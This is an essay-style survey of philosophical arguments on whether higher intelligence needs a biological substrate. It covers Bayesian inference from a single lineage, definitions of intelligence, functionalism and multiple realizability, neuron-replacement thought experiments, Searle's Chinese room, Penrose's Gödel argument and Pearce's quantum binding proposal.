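# Whether higher intelligence requires a biological substrate

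## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Whether higher intelligence requires a biological substrate is a question in philosophy of mind, artificial intelligence and evolutionary biology. A substrate is the physical material and processes that realise a mind or a computation, such as neurons or silicon. Some writers hold that only living organisms can have higher intelligence, and a few of them tie it to reproduction or sex. Others hold that intelligence depends on how a system is organised, and that any material that can support that organisation will do.

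Before computers, every known higher intelligence was a living animal, produced by evolution, from a lineage that reproduced sexually. The first group can argue from this undisputed observation that higher intelligence may require these traits, but the observation alone gives almost no support to that conclusion.

### The inference from a single lineage

One hypothesis is that intelligence can occur only in organisms. Another is that other materials would work just as well, but nothing on Earth could assemble them into a thinking system until some organism became clever enough to try. Both predict that the record up to the middle of the twentieth century would contain intelligent animals and no other intelligent systems. If E is that record, then P(E | biology is necessary) and P(E | biology merely came first) are both close to 1. Their ratio is therefore also close to 1, so by Bayes' rule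 E leaves the odds between the two hypotheses roughly unchanged. The record since the arrival of computers can change those odds, because the hypotheses predict different things from then on.

Biologists face this problem when they compare species. Every living mammal species feeds its young on milk and has three small bones in the middle ear, but this doesn't show that milk requires ear bones. The thousands of mammal species inherited both features from common ancestors, so they amount to roughly one observation. *Inferring Methionine Sulfoxidation and serine Phosphorylation crosstalk from Phylogenetic analyses* explains that the biologists Maddison and FitzJohn call this pattern "Darwin's scenario", in which two traits arise in one ancestor from separate causes and its descendants keep each trait for separate reasons. Statistical tests that treat the descendants as independent cases will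 show a strong link between the traits where there may be none.

It helps if a combination of traits has arisen several times. *How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* makes the point that a single origin does not rule out a causal explanation, but that many origins give a researcher far more power to test one. Clever animals did arise more than once, and crows and octopuses are the usual examples. These cases can tell us something about the value of large brains or flexible limbs. They tell us very little about whether intelligence needs living cells or a history of natural selection, because crows, octopuses and humans all have those, from ancestors much older than any brain. The features in dispute do not vary across the sample. (Sex varies somewhat, since some animals reproduce without it.)

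Anyone who wants to show that a shared feature is necessary has to explain what the feature does for intelligence and why nothing else could do it.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Higher intelligence here means abstract reasoning, long-range planning and open-ended learning across many domains, at or above the human level. This describes a level of ability but leaves open what intelligence itself is, and the choice of definition can decide in advance whether intelligence requires a biological substrate.

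Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the definition best suited to artificial intelligence. They collected definitions by psychologists and identified common features: an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and an emphasis on learning, which implies that the individual does not know the environment fully in advance. They summarize these as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition does not list reasoning and planning but covers them indirectly, because an agent that lacked them would fail in many environments. It also allows for useful capacities that humans lack.

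Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened to the agent so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in a given environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's score, Υ, is the weighted sum of V across all environments in E. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does extremely well in one environment of small weight and badly in nearly all the others. A simple learner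 that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

The formula doesn't refer to what the agent is made of. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition free of any particular hardware, "such as silicon or biological neurons", and they allow π to be a human pressing buttons. This leaves open the possibility that a machine could score as high as a person, but doesn't show that one can. Nobody can compute K exactly, so any real test is an approximation. The definition would also count an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this because they think what matters is how well a system works. Someone who thinks intelligence lies in how a system arrives at its answers will find the definition too broad.

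Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, offers a rival definition of intelligence. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) In his view the concept of intelligence only makes sense with reference to biology, and biologically "intelligence is the ability to survive". If so, intelligence requires life, because only living things survive in the relevant sense.

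The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows from how it defines "intelligence". Under the survival definition, a machine that takes no part in keeping itself going is not intelligent, even if it proves new theorems, plans ten years of research and learns unfamiliar trades. We would then need another word for its abilities, and could ask whether those require a biological substrate, which is the question we started with.

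The survival definition also fits badly with what people want the word for. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They also describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes" every time, and at the thirteenth "yes" the questioner shoots. A player too dim to have spotted the pattern might say "no" and live. Bruiger has a fair reply to this second case, since an ability to survive concerns what usually happens and one lucky escape does not count against it. The bacteria are more awkward. Bruiger in fact grants that all living things are "tautologically successful" and so intelligent. But a definition on which a bacterium and a physicist both qualify, simply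 by being alive, says nothing about *higher* intelligence. (He has a separate argument, that a system can have goals of its own only if it maintains itself, and that one does not depend on the definition.)

Tying intelligence to life by definition need not exclude machines, either, because the meaning of "life" can be widened to include them. Paquette (2020), in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to change and treats life and intelligence as almost synonymous. He concludes that anyone who accepts intelligence in a non-biological substrate must also accept life without water and oxygen. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, defines intelligence more broadly. He calls an agent intelligent if it transforms information to fulfil its goals better, with an observer deciding what those goals are. He lists survival as a possible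 goal, along with happiness, power and understanding, and it seems right to treat survival as one thing an intelligent system may be good at.

### Four claims that travel together

The statement that intelligence "must be biological" can mean at least four things:

- The material must be biological, for instance neurons or other living cells.
- The system must be alive, in the sense that it maintains and repairs itself.
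- The system must have evolved by natural selection.
- The system's lineage must reproduce sexually.

Every human being satisfies all four, which makes them easy to confuse, but other cases satisfy only some of them. Neurons growing on an electrode array are biological material, but they do not form an organism that could feed itself. A silicon robot that gathered its own energy and replaced its worn parts would arguably be alive with no biological material in it. An exact copy of a person, assembled molecule by molecule, would be flesh and blood but have no ancestors. Programmers can also breed software by variation and selection, with or without mixing two parents, and the result has evolved, in a sense, but is not alive.

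An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. In *A biological lens on artificial general intelligence and consciousness*, an editorial that was not peer reviewed, Yeralan (2025) conjectures that human-like intelligence requires reproduction or self-replication. That does not mean it requires sex, since bacteria reproduce without it. *Biological species is the only possible form of existence for higher organisms* (2010), an opinion article, discusses sex, but its subject is complex organisms, not intelligence. Applying its argument to intelligence requires the further premise that only complex organisms can be highly intelligent, which is the point in dispute.

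Someone can reject the first claim and still deny that simulating a brain would produce a mind. Gershenson, for example, thinks researchers should study how intelligent systems are organised rather than what they are made of, and he counts swarms and robots as intelligent. But he denies that a computer simulation of every particle in a brain would produce anything like a mind, partly because interactions keep producing new information at several scales at once.

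### Needed now, or needed once

A constitutive requirement is something a system must have now to be intelligent. An origin requirement is something needed for intelligence to arise, which may not be needed afterwards. Masons building a stone arch need a wooden frame to hold the stones until the last one is in place, and then they remove it, so the frame is an origin requirement for the arch. The strength of the stones is a constitutive requirement, because the arch needs it for as long as it stands.

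The claims about material and being alive are most naturally read as constitutive, while those about evolution and sex look like origin requirements. A person who never has children is no less intelligent for it, so if sex matters to intelligence, it must matter through the person's ancestry.

If intelligence requires an evolutionary origin, people can still try to copy an evolved intelligence without repeating its history. Any machine that humans build also has evolution behind it indirectly, since its builders evolved. Someone who argues from origins has to explain why neither of these is enough. One possible explanation is that an internal state's history is part of what makes it the state it is. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad 2024) mentions accounts of perception on which a creature perceives a property only if its internal state varies with that property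 under the conditions in which natural selection favoured the state. On such an account, an exact copy with no history would not perceive anything. Someone could make the same argument about intelligence, but it fails on Legg and Hutter's definition, because the copy would act just as the original does and would get the same score.

People also mean different things when they say that a machine "cannot" be intelligent. Saad, writing about consciousness, asks what the laws of nature permit, and this is the useful standard for intelligence too. By this standard, it does not matter whether intelligent machines could exist in a universe with other laws, or whether engineers can build one soon or at an affordable price. Having to rerun a billion years of evolution to make a machine intelligent would be a very serious obstacle, but not an impossibility. Failed attempts are evidence that building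 an intelligent machine is difficult, but to show that it is impossible, someone has to identify a function that intelligence requires and give a reason why no non-biological process could perform it.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Many writers in this dispute switch freely between discussing intelligence and discussing consciousness. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by what a system can do, whereas consciousness concerns whether the system has experiences. They treat consciousness as relevant only so far as it makes a measurable difference to performance. Bruiger agrees that a definition of intelligence need not mention experience, though he leaves open whether a machine could reach the human level without some equivalent of it. Saad's paper is about consciousness alone, but one of his points also applies to intelligence. Even a perfect correlation in humans between consciousness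 and some neural state would not rule out conscious machines, because the neural state might also correlate perfectly with a functional state, one that plays a certain causal role, and consciousness might depend on the functional state. The same ambiguity would arise if intelligence were found to correlate with a certain kind of brain tissue. An argument that only organisms can be conscious bears on intelligence only if its author also shows that intelligence depends on consciousness.

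### Three questions for any requirement

Since the argument has to rest on mechanism, it helps to ask of each feature that someone calls necessary what it did for organisms, whether a machine needs that done, and whether a machine can get it done another way.

Flight is a convenient test case. Birds flap to get both lift, which holds them up, and thrust, which drives them forward. An aircraft needs both too, but it gets lift from a fixed wing and thrust from a propeller or a jet. Flight therefore does not require flapping, even though every flying bird flaps. Feathers give a bird a light, smooth surface, keep it warm and help it attract a mate. An aircraft needs only the surface, which can be made of metal. But physics requires a winged aircraft to push air downwards to stay up, as a bird does, whatever the aircraft is made of.

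Bruiger objects to the example, arguing that birds and aircraft have more in common than aerodynamics because both fly to fulfill an intention to move freely in three dimensions and get from one place to another. These are a creature's motives, and in the case of aircraft they come from the people who made them. If we think of intelligence in the same way, it is as firmly rooted in biological needs as flight is.

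Bruiger is right that nobody would have built aircraft without wanting to go somewhere, but an aircraft flies just as well whether that motive belongs to its pilot or to an engineer who died years ago. His objection therefore gives at most an origin requirement for flight. Bruiger can answer that intelligence is different because goals are part of it, and that a tool which pursues its maker's goals has only its maker's intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition includes goals, but it represents them as a reward signal from the environment and does not specify whose they are. They admit that this is a simplification, since in humans the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent. Such a system could belong to an organism, to a machine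 or to the machine's owner, so Bruiger must also show that only a self-maintaining system can have goals that count toward intelligence.

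## The view that intelligence depends on organisation, not material

The main philosophical reason to think a machine could be intelligent is functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is, whatever material it occurs in. Pain is the usual example, including in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. Injury causes pain, which causes a belief that one is hurt, a wish for the pain to stop, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injured part. For a functionalist, any internal state with those causes and effects is pain.

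The states involved in intelligence can be defined by what they do, just as a mousetrap can. A spring-loaded bar and a sheet of glue have almost nothing in common physically, but both are mousetraps because both catch mice. Similarly, a plan is something that an agent forms from its goals and beliefs, that guides what it does next, and that it revises when a step fails. Whether silicon can hold a plan then depends on whether anything in silicon can play that role.

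### Putnam's argument

Functionalists have relied heavily on multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical kinds can realise the same mental state. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced it in 1967 to attack the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. His argument has two premises:

1. Different physical kinds can realise at least some kinds of mental state.
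2. If different physical kinds can realise a kind of mental state, it is not identical to any one of them.

It follows that some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind. To support the first premise, Putnam (1975) argued in *The nature of mental states* that his opponents must find a physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in when the animal is in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. They must also find one for hunger and for every other psychological state. A single psychological state with different physical bases in a mammal and an octopus would refute their theory, and Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that there is one. He conceded that evolution might instead have arrived at the same physical basis for pain everywhere, since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes out of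 different kinds of cells.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He pictured the organism as a machine with a table of instructions. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of every possible next state and movement. It describes the internal states only by how they lead to one another and to behaviour, so neurons, circuits or anything else could realise them. He added that the table of a creature capable of pain would probably have to include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience.

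Putnam's argument concludes only that a mental state need not have the same physical basis in every species. Hunger might have one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses and still be impossible outside living tissue. David Lewis pointed out that identity theorists can easily accept this variation. Pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 03 one week and 61 the next. This reply preserves the identity theory but gives up the idea that a mental state needs the same material everywhere. It leaves open whether silicon is a suitable material, and evidence from animals is one place to look for an answer.

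### Problem solving in other brains and bodies

New Caledonian crows cut hooked tools from twigs and use them to pull grubs out of wood. In laboratory tests, members of the crow family have dropped stones into a tube of water until floating food came within reach. Octopuses learn to open jars to get at a crab inside, and some carry halves of coconut shells across the sea floor to shelter in later.

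Birds and octopuses behave intelligently with brains quite unlike ours. Birds lack the six-layered cortex that mammals use for much of their learning and planning, and the corresponding cells in a bird's forebrain mostly sit in clusters. An octopus has around half a billion neurons, more than half of them in its arms. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals lived over 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain, so large brains evolved separately in the two lineages.

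Crows and octopuses are good evidence that flexible problem solving doesn't require a mammal's brain layout. But neither comes near the human level in abstract reasoning or long-range planning, and both use neurons, as mammals do. The similarity extends to molecules. The philosopher John Bickle points to experiments on fruit flies, sea slugs and mice in which the same chain of signalling molecules helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When experimenters altered one protein in the chain, the animals could form short-term memories but not lasting ones. Ken Aizawa, who defends multiple realization, replies that the proteins differ from species to species. That is true, but those differences are tiny compared with the difference between a neuron and a transistor.

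Bickle attributes the shared molecules to common descent, because changes to a cell's basic machinery nearly always harm it and lineages therefore keep what they inherited. This shared inheritance is weak evidence that intelligence needs those molecules, just as mammals' shared inheritance of milk and ear bones is weak evidence that producing milk requires ear bones.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, look beyond neurons. They start from a definition attributed to William James, on which intelligence is "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", and argue that many unconventional substrates could have it. Their examples include:

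- **Tadpoles.** Experimenters grew tadpoles with eyes on their tails. The optic nerves reached the spinal cord and not the brain, but the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw.
- **Flatworms.** Barium destroys a flatworm's head. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, and in these new heads researchers found changes involving only a handful of its tens of thousands of genes. Nothing in the animal's history had prepared it for this.
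- **Newts.** Eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule, as seen in cross-section. When experimenters made the cells larger, fewer of them built the same tube, and at the largest size a single cell bent round on itself to leave the hole.

The flatworm and newt cases are surprising, and they extend flexible problem solving to cells that are not part of any nervous system. All the same, the cells are alive. For non-living systems Pezzulo and Levin have thinner evidence, such as simple sorting programs that work around defects. They also say that current AI largely lacks the flexibility of living things. (They declare that a company interested in biologically inspired AI sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.)

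Building a kidney tubule is also a long way from higher intelligence. Pezzulo and Levin connect the two with the "cognitive light cone", which is how far a system's goals extend in space and time. A bacterium responds to sugar nearby, while a person may work to stabilise food prices over the coming century. It is reasonable to put both on one scale, but this doesn't show that a material which supports the low end could support the high end.

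### The objection about coarse description

Some critics think even the animal evidence is weaker than it looks. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers make multiple realization look common by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. Humans and octopuses share a psychological state if any animal that seeks food counts as hungry, and they have different brain states if every difference in wiring counts. If both minds and brains are described coarsely, the brain states match too, and if both are described finely, human hunger differs from octopus hunger. Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists have successfully studied human vision through the brains of monkeys, which would be strange if the mechanisms varied freely between species. But Lawrence Shapiro, himself a critic of multiple realization, later pointed out that such studies compare structures the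 species inherited from a common ancestor, where multiple realization is least likely.

Thomas Polger and Shapiro set out a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems must do the same thing in relevantly different ways, and those differences must contribute to their doing the same thing. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one fail because they pull corks in the same way. A well-known case involving ferrets also fails. Experimenters rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but they did worse than normal ferrets on visual tests. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the different brain tissue went with a different visual ability. They accept that the camera-like eyes of vertebrates and the compound eyes of insects pass the test. But they think genuine cases are too rare among minds to support functionalism,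 and, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports, they question whether researchers have good reason to expect more.

Functionalists have several answers. Aizawa argues that differences in the parts can compensate for one another and produce exactly the same result, just as a rectangle two metres by six has the same area as one three metres by four. This matters because critics usually look for some small difference in the result. Carrie Figdor points out that brain scans often show different regions active in different people doing the same task, and even in one person on different occasions. She doesn't count every such case as multiple realization, but thinks enough of them do count to make it a live hypothesis. Mazviita Chirimuuta observes that living systems keep functioning steadily while their parts change. She adds that Polger and Shapiro's test would probably exclude many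 such cases, which suggests to her that the test is at fault.

The critics' objection is simpler to answer for intelligence. They ask whether two creatures share the same mental state, but substrate independence about intelligence only requires that another material can support the same level of ability. One person may plan a journey by picturing a map and another by listing the turns. Both can plan journeys, even if a psychologist decides that they use different mental processes. Shapiro complains that very coarse generalisations, such as that all mousetraps catch mice, are "numbingly dull". He is right if the aim is to discover laws of psychology, but whether another material could support intelligence is a coarse question, like whether a glue board could catch a mouse.

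The objection weakens the claim that a machine could have *our* beliefs and memories more than the claim that it could be intelligent. But it does weaken one argument that machines could be intelligent. If nature has rarely realised the same mental function in different ways, it gives us little reason to expect that engineers can swap the material freely.

### The argument from computation

A different argument doesn't depend on the animal record:

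1. Physical processes in the brain and body produce a person's intelligent behaviour.
2. Some program can compute those processes precisely enough to preserve the behaviour.
3. A universal computer can run any program, if it has enough memory and time.
4. Therefore a universal computer with enough memory and time, and with suitable inputs and outputs, can produce the behaviour.

Someone who thinks an immaterial soul does part of our reasoning will reject the premise about physical processes. The premise about universal computers rests on Alan Turing's proof that a single machine can imitate any other machine of the kind he defined, given a description of it. Ordinary computers can do this too, within the limits of their memory.

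Gershenson doubts that Turing's definition of computation suits minds, because a Turing machine takes in nothing new once it has started and delivers a result only when it stops, while a mind keeps adapting and never reaches a final answer. This is a fair description of one run of the machine, but a computer can control a robot through a long series of short runs. Each run takes in the latest sensor readings and the stored results of the previous run, then outputs a movement and an updated store. Putnam's table has the same form. Gershenson links his other objection, that interactions keep producing new information, to computational irreducibility, which means that the outcome can be found only by working through every step. A simulation does work through every step, so irreducibility makes it slow but doesn't make its results wrong.

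Nobody has proved the premise that a program can simulate a brain precisely enough, but it requires less precision than it may appear to. Brains are noisy, and the same stimulus produces somewhat different activity each time. Small errors would grow and soon lead a simulated person to make different choices from the original, but the original would also choose differently on another day. The program only has to stay within the range of variation that leaves the person's competence intact. A program that reached the same competence without copying the brain would support the argument equally well. The premise would fail if competence depended on some process that no program could approximate, and critics can be asked to identify such a process.

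The condition of "enough memory and time" can be impossible to meet in practice. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that runs on a table of ready-made answers like the one Legg and Hutter discuss. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version that runs on spreadsheets. The computer finds the current pattern of sensory signals in one column, reads the movement to make from the next, and reads from a third which sheet to open for the following moment. With the right entries, it would behave exactly as a given person would, but it would need more resources than the physical universe contains. Programs that need far fewer resources than Blockhead could still be too large or too slow. Speed matters because an agent must, for example, notice an approaching car in time to avoid it.

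The argument therefore needs a further premise, that some program can produce intelligent behaviour with the memory and time our universe allows. Even then, it shows only that a machine could behave intelligently. John Searle would say that such a machine might understand nothing, but Legg and Hutter define intelligence by behaviour.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Another argument is based on replacing the material of a working brain piece by piece. Chalmers (1995) gives a careful version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defines a system's functional organisation by the number of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's state depends on earlier states and on inputs to the system. These rules also determine the system's outputs. Two systems made of different materials can have the same functional organisation.

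The replacement goes as follows:

1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a silicon chip. Tiny devices convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital form, and convert the chip's results back into the signals that the neuron would have sent.
2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now communicate digitally, so the converters between them are no longer necessary.
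3. The region of silicon grows, with biochemistry only at its edges. If other brain cells, such as the glia that surround neurons, affect the processing, chips replace them as well.
4. Eventually chips have replaced every neuron, and converters connect them to the body.

The reasoning works like mathematical induction. Suppose the brain behaves normally after some number of replacements. If the next chip responds to every input exactly as its neuron would have, including the way the neuron changes as it learns, the rest of the brain, and therefore the muscles, will receive the same signals as before. This holds at each step, so the all-silicon brain will prove theorems, plan journeys and learn languages as well as the original did.

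Chalmers is mainly concerned with consciousness. He asks what happens to the person's experience along the way, and argues that it would be implausible for it to fade while the person went on describing it as vivid. The point about intelligence doesn't depend on that argument, because a person whose experience had faded halfway through would, by construction, still say and do what the original would and solve the same problems.

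The thought experiment can't establish that suitable chips are possible. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle, which holds that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, is compatible with laws of nature that let only neurons, glia and similar materials realise that organisation. The induction has the same limit, since it shows only what would follow if there were a perfect replacement part.

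### Whether chemistry belongs to the neuron's role

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) argues that an artificial replacement for a neuron may well be impossible. She accepts that roles define mental states, but thinks philosophers have described a neuron's role far too simply, as adding up electrical pulses and sending out a pulse of its own. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, which diffuses through tissue without following the wiring. They use ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, as a signal. Single branches of a neuron can release transmitters locally with little effect on the rest of the cell. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. The timing of these processes also matters.

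A replacement for a neuron would have to take in and release the right chemicals at the right moments, and change itself as the neuron does. Cao claims that the more of this we count as the neuron's job, the fewer materials can do it, until perhaps only something very like a living cell can. She gives the example of a green brain. Colour has nothing to do with how a brain works, but it may be that no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

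Pelczar explains that Block thinks biology contributes something to the mind besides its function, whereas Cao thinks it performs functions that nothing else can. An engineer could in principle prove Cao wrong by building a non-biological part that performs them. Cao also denies that simulation is an easy alternative. Simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a brain might be physically impossible in the space and time available.

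A functionalist can reply by replacing larger parts of the brain. If a chemical carries messages only between cells inside one region, someone who replaces the whole region doesn't need to reproduce the chemical, only the region's effects at its boundary. Pelczar in effect draws the boundary around the whole brain. On his view, believing, desiring and being intelligent are a matter of how activity in the neurons that drive the body depends on earlier activity in the neurons that receive signals from it. He argues that natural selection favours genes for brains mainly because of the behaviour the brains produce, and affects their internal wiring mainly through that behaviour. Since brains evolved for intelligence much as lungs evolved for breathing, he concludes that intelligence consists in these input-output properties. He admits that an opponent can still insist that *how* the brain produces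 behaviour is part of intelligence.

Cao's objection is therefore strongest against a chip that replaces a single neuron, which has chemical neighbours on every side, and weakest against a replacement for the whole brain. But replacing neurons one at a time was attractive because each step looked small and safe, and a functionalist who gives this reply loses that advantage. Replacing a whole brain at once is a large step, and the case that it would work rests on the argument from computation, which has an unproved premise about precision and requires fast computation.

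Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about other materials matching very specific capacities in restricted conditions, where fewer of a brain's functional properties matter. She doubts that they could match everything a typical brain does in ordinary life. Higher intelligence lies somewhere between the two, because it covers many domains but leaves out much of what brains do, such as controlling breathing and regulating body temperature. Her argument would count against intelligent machines if the chemistry she describes contributes to reasoning, planning or learning in a way that no other mechanism could replace at a workable speed.

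## The view that neural tissue does what digital hardware cannot

Cao leaves open whether reasoning needs the chemistry she describes, but other critics are more definite about what digital machines lack. Some argue that a computer can't be intelligent because it can't understand or experience anything. This follows only if intelligence depends on understanding or experience. Others argue from the physics of the brain, which computes with continuous quantities, at many scales at once, on about 20 watts.

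### Searle's Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could work out that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories.

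In a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to pass out in response to others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he passes out as answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

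Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher David Cole considers an ordinary conversation. If someone outside writes "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be Searle's or draw on his memories and opinions. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his own failure to understand it is little evidence that no one does.

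Cole's reply seems good, but the question about intelligence doesn't depend on it. Searle stipulates that nobody outside the room could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He then extends the story to a robot, whose camera signals reach him as more Chinese symbols and whose limbs move according to the symbols he passes out. He therefore assumes that a program can do what a speaker does, and asks what is still missing. He can't add the premise that such a performance requires understanding, because that would make his own thought experiment impossible.

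Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle as writing that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that the prospect of their rising up and killing us is therefore no real danger. They would have no intelligence if intelligence requires understanding in Searle's sense. But it doesn't follow that they would be harmless, because a robot that moves exactly as if it had a plan will do the same damage whether or not it has one.

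He also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. That's true of rain, because getting drenched takes water, but a simulated calculator gives real sums. Similarly, a reader can check a written proof, and it is just as valid if whatever wrote it understood nothing.

Searle thinks the brain has "causal powers" that a program lacks, and he compares the production of understanding to photosynthesis. Whether something other than chlorophyll could photosynthesise is an empirical question, and he thinks the same is true of whether something other than a brain could understand. He accepts that Martians might have minds made of different stuff, and that engineers may one day build devices with the right powers. He claims that nothing understands solely because it runs the right program, which is much weaker than claiming that minds need biological material. He doesn't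 say which of the brain's many causal powers matter, so an engineer would not know which ones to duplicate.

The room's one serious defect as an intelligent agent is its slowness. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text one word or word fragment at a time. A model with 400 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications for each fragment, which would take a man about 25,000 years at one per second. Daniel Dennett argues that anything so slow isn't intelligent, because it can't keep up with its surroundings. Tim Maudlin disagrees and thinks slowness rules out neither thought nor consciousness. If intelligence is measured by success in an environment, Dennett is right about the man in the room. But an electronic computer does the same steps in a fraction of a second, so the slowness comes from the man rather than the program.

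### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians can establish truths that no computer could. He develops an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961.

The argument concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could list everything that follows from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it doesn't prove G(F), which makes G(F) true.

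Penrose's argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some algorithm captures everything mathematicians can establish about arithmetic. Then there is a formal system F that proves exactly those results.
2. What mathematicians can establish is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G(F).
4. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. They can therefore establish something that F does not prove, which contradicts the supposition.

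The standard objection, which Putnam made as early as 1960, is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To get further than F, mathematicians must know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that certain short, familiar lists of axioms are consistent, but the F in this argument would have to describe everything human mathematicians can work out. Nobody has written F down, and it might be as complicated as a brain. A mathematician given a copy could not tell that it was consistent or that it described her. Confidence that axioms are consistent isn't enough either. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that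 they led to a contradiction.

Penrose replies that mathematicians correct such mistakes, and that he means only the results they regard as unassailable after every check. He thinks they know that these results are sound, and his second argument starts from this knowledge. A mathematician who supposed that she was F could infer that F is sound, add that inference to F, and then see that the Gödel statement for the enlarged system is true. Chalmers answered in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that assuming a being knows it is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, even if the being is not a computer. If Chalmers is right, we have to reject that assumption but can still suppose that we are computers.

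It is also unclear whether mathematicians can do anything with Gödel's theorem that a machine can't. A programmer can instruct a computer to take any system F and add the statement that F is consistent. The enlarged system proves F's Gödel statement, G(F), but has a Gödel statement of its own, so the computer can repeat the step. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939. At each stage, a human or machine continuing the sequence must assume that the previous system is consistent, which that system could not prove.

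If Penrose were right, the brain would have to use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He suggests one that occurs when quantum states collapse, and with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff he has proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Such a process would rule out digital computers, but not an artificial device that used the same physics.

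### Pearce's argument from unified experience

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, also thinks that the brain uses quantum physics, but he considers Penrose unwise to base the argument on higher mathematics, since natural selection has presumably never favoured a talent for non-computable functions. Pearce instead looks for the brain's advantage in perception, which is hundreds of millions of years older than mathematics.

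Separate groups of neurons respond to a ball's colour, edges and motion, but we see one moving red ball, in one scene, from one point of view. The binding problem is the question of how this happens. Pearce argues that cells which merely exchange signals could never produce such unity, just as the people of China would not become one conscious subject however they communicated. He conjectures that widely separated neurons briefly share a single quantum state, and that each of these states is a moment of unified experience. On this view, a classical computer, which doesn't use quantum states to compute, would never have a unified mind.

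According to Pearce, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such a state could survive in a warm brain for about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times longer. Pearce accepts the estimate and supposes that experience consists of an extremely fast sequence of these states. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) admits that his proposal is "little more than philosophical hand-waving" until someone has instruments sensitive enough to detect the states.

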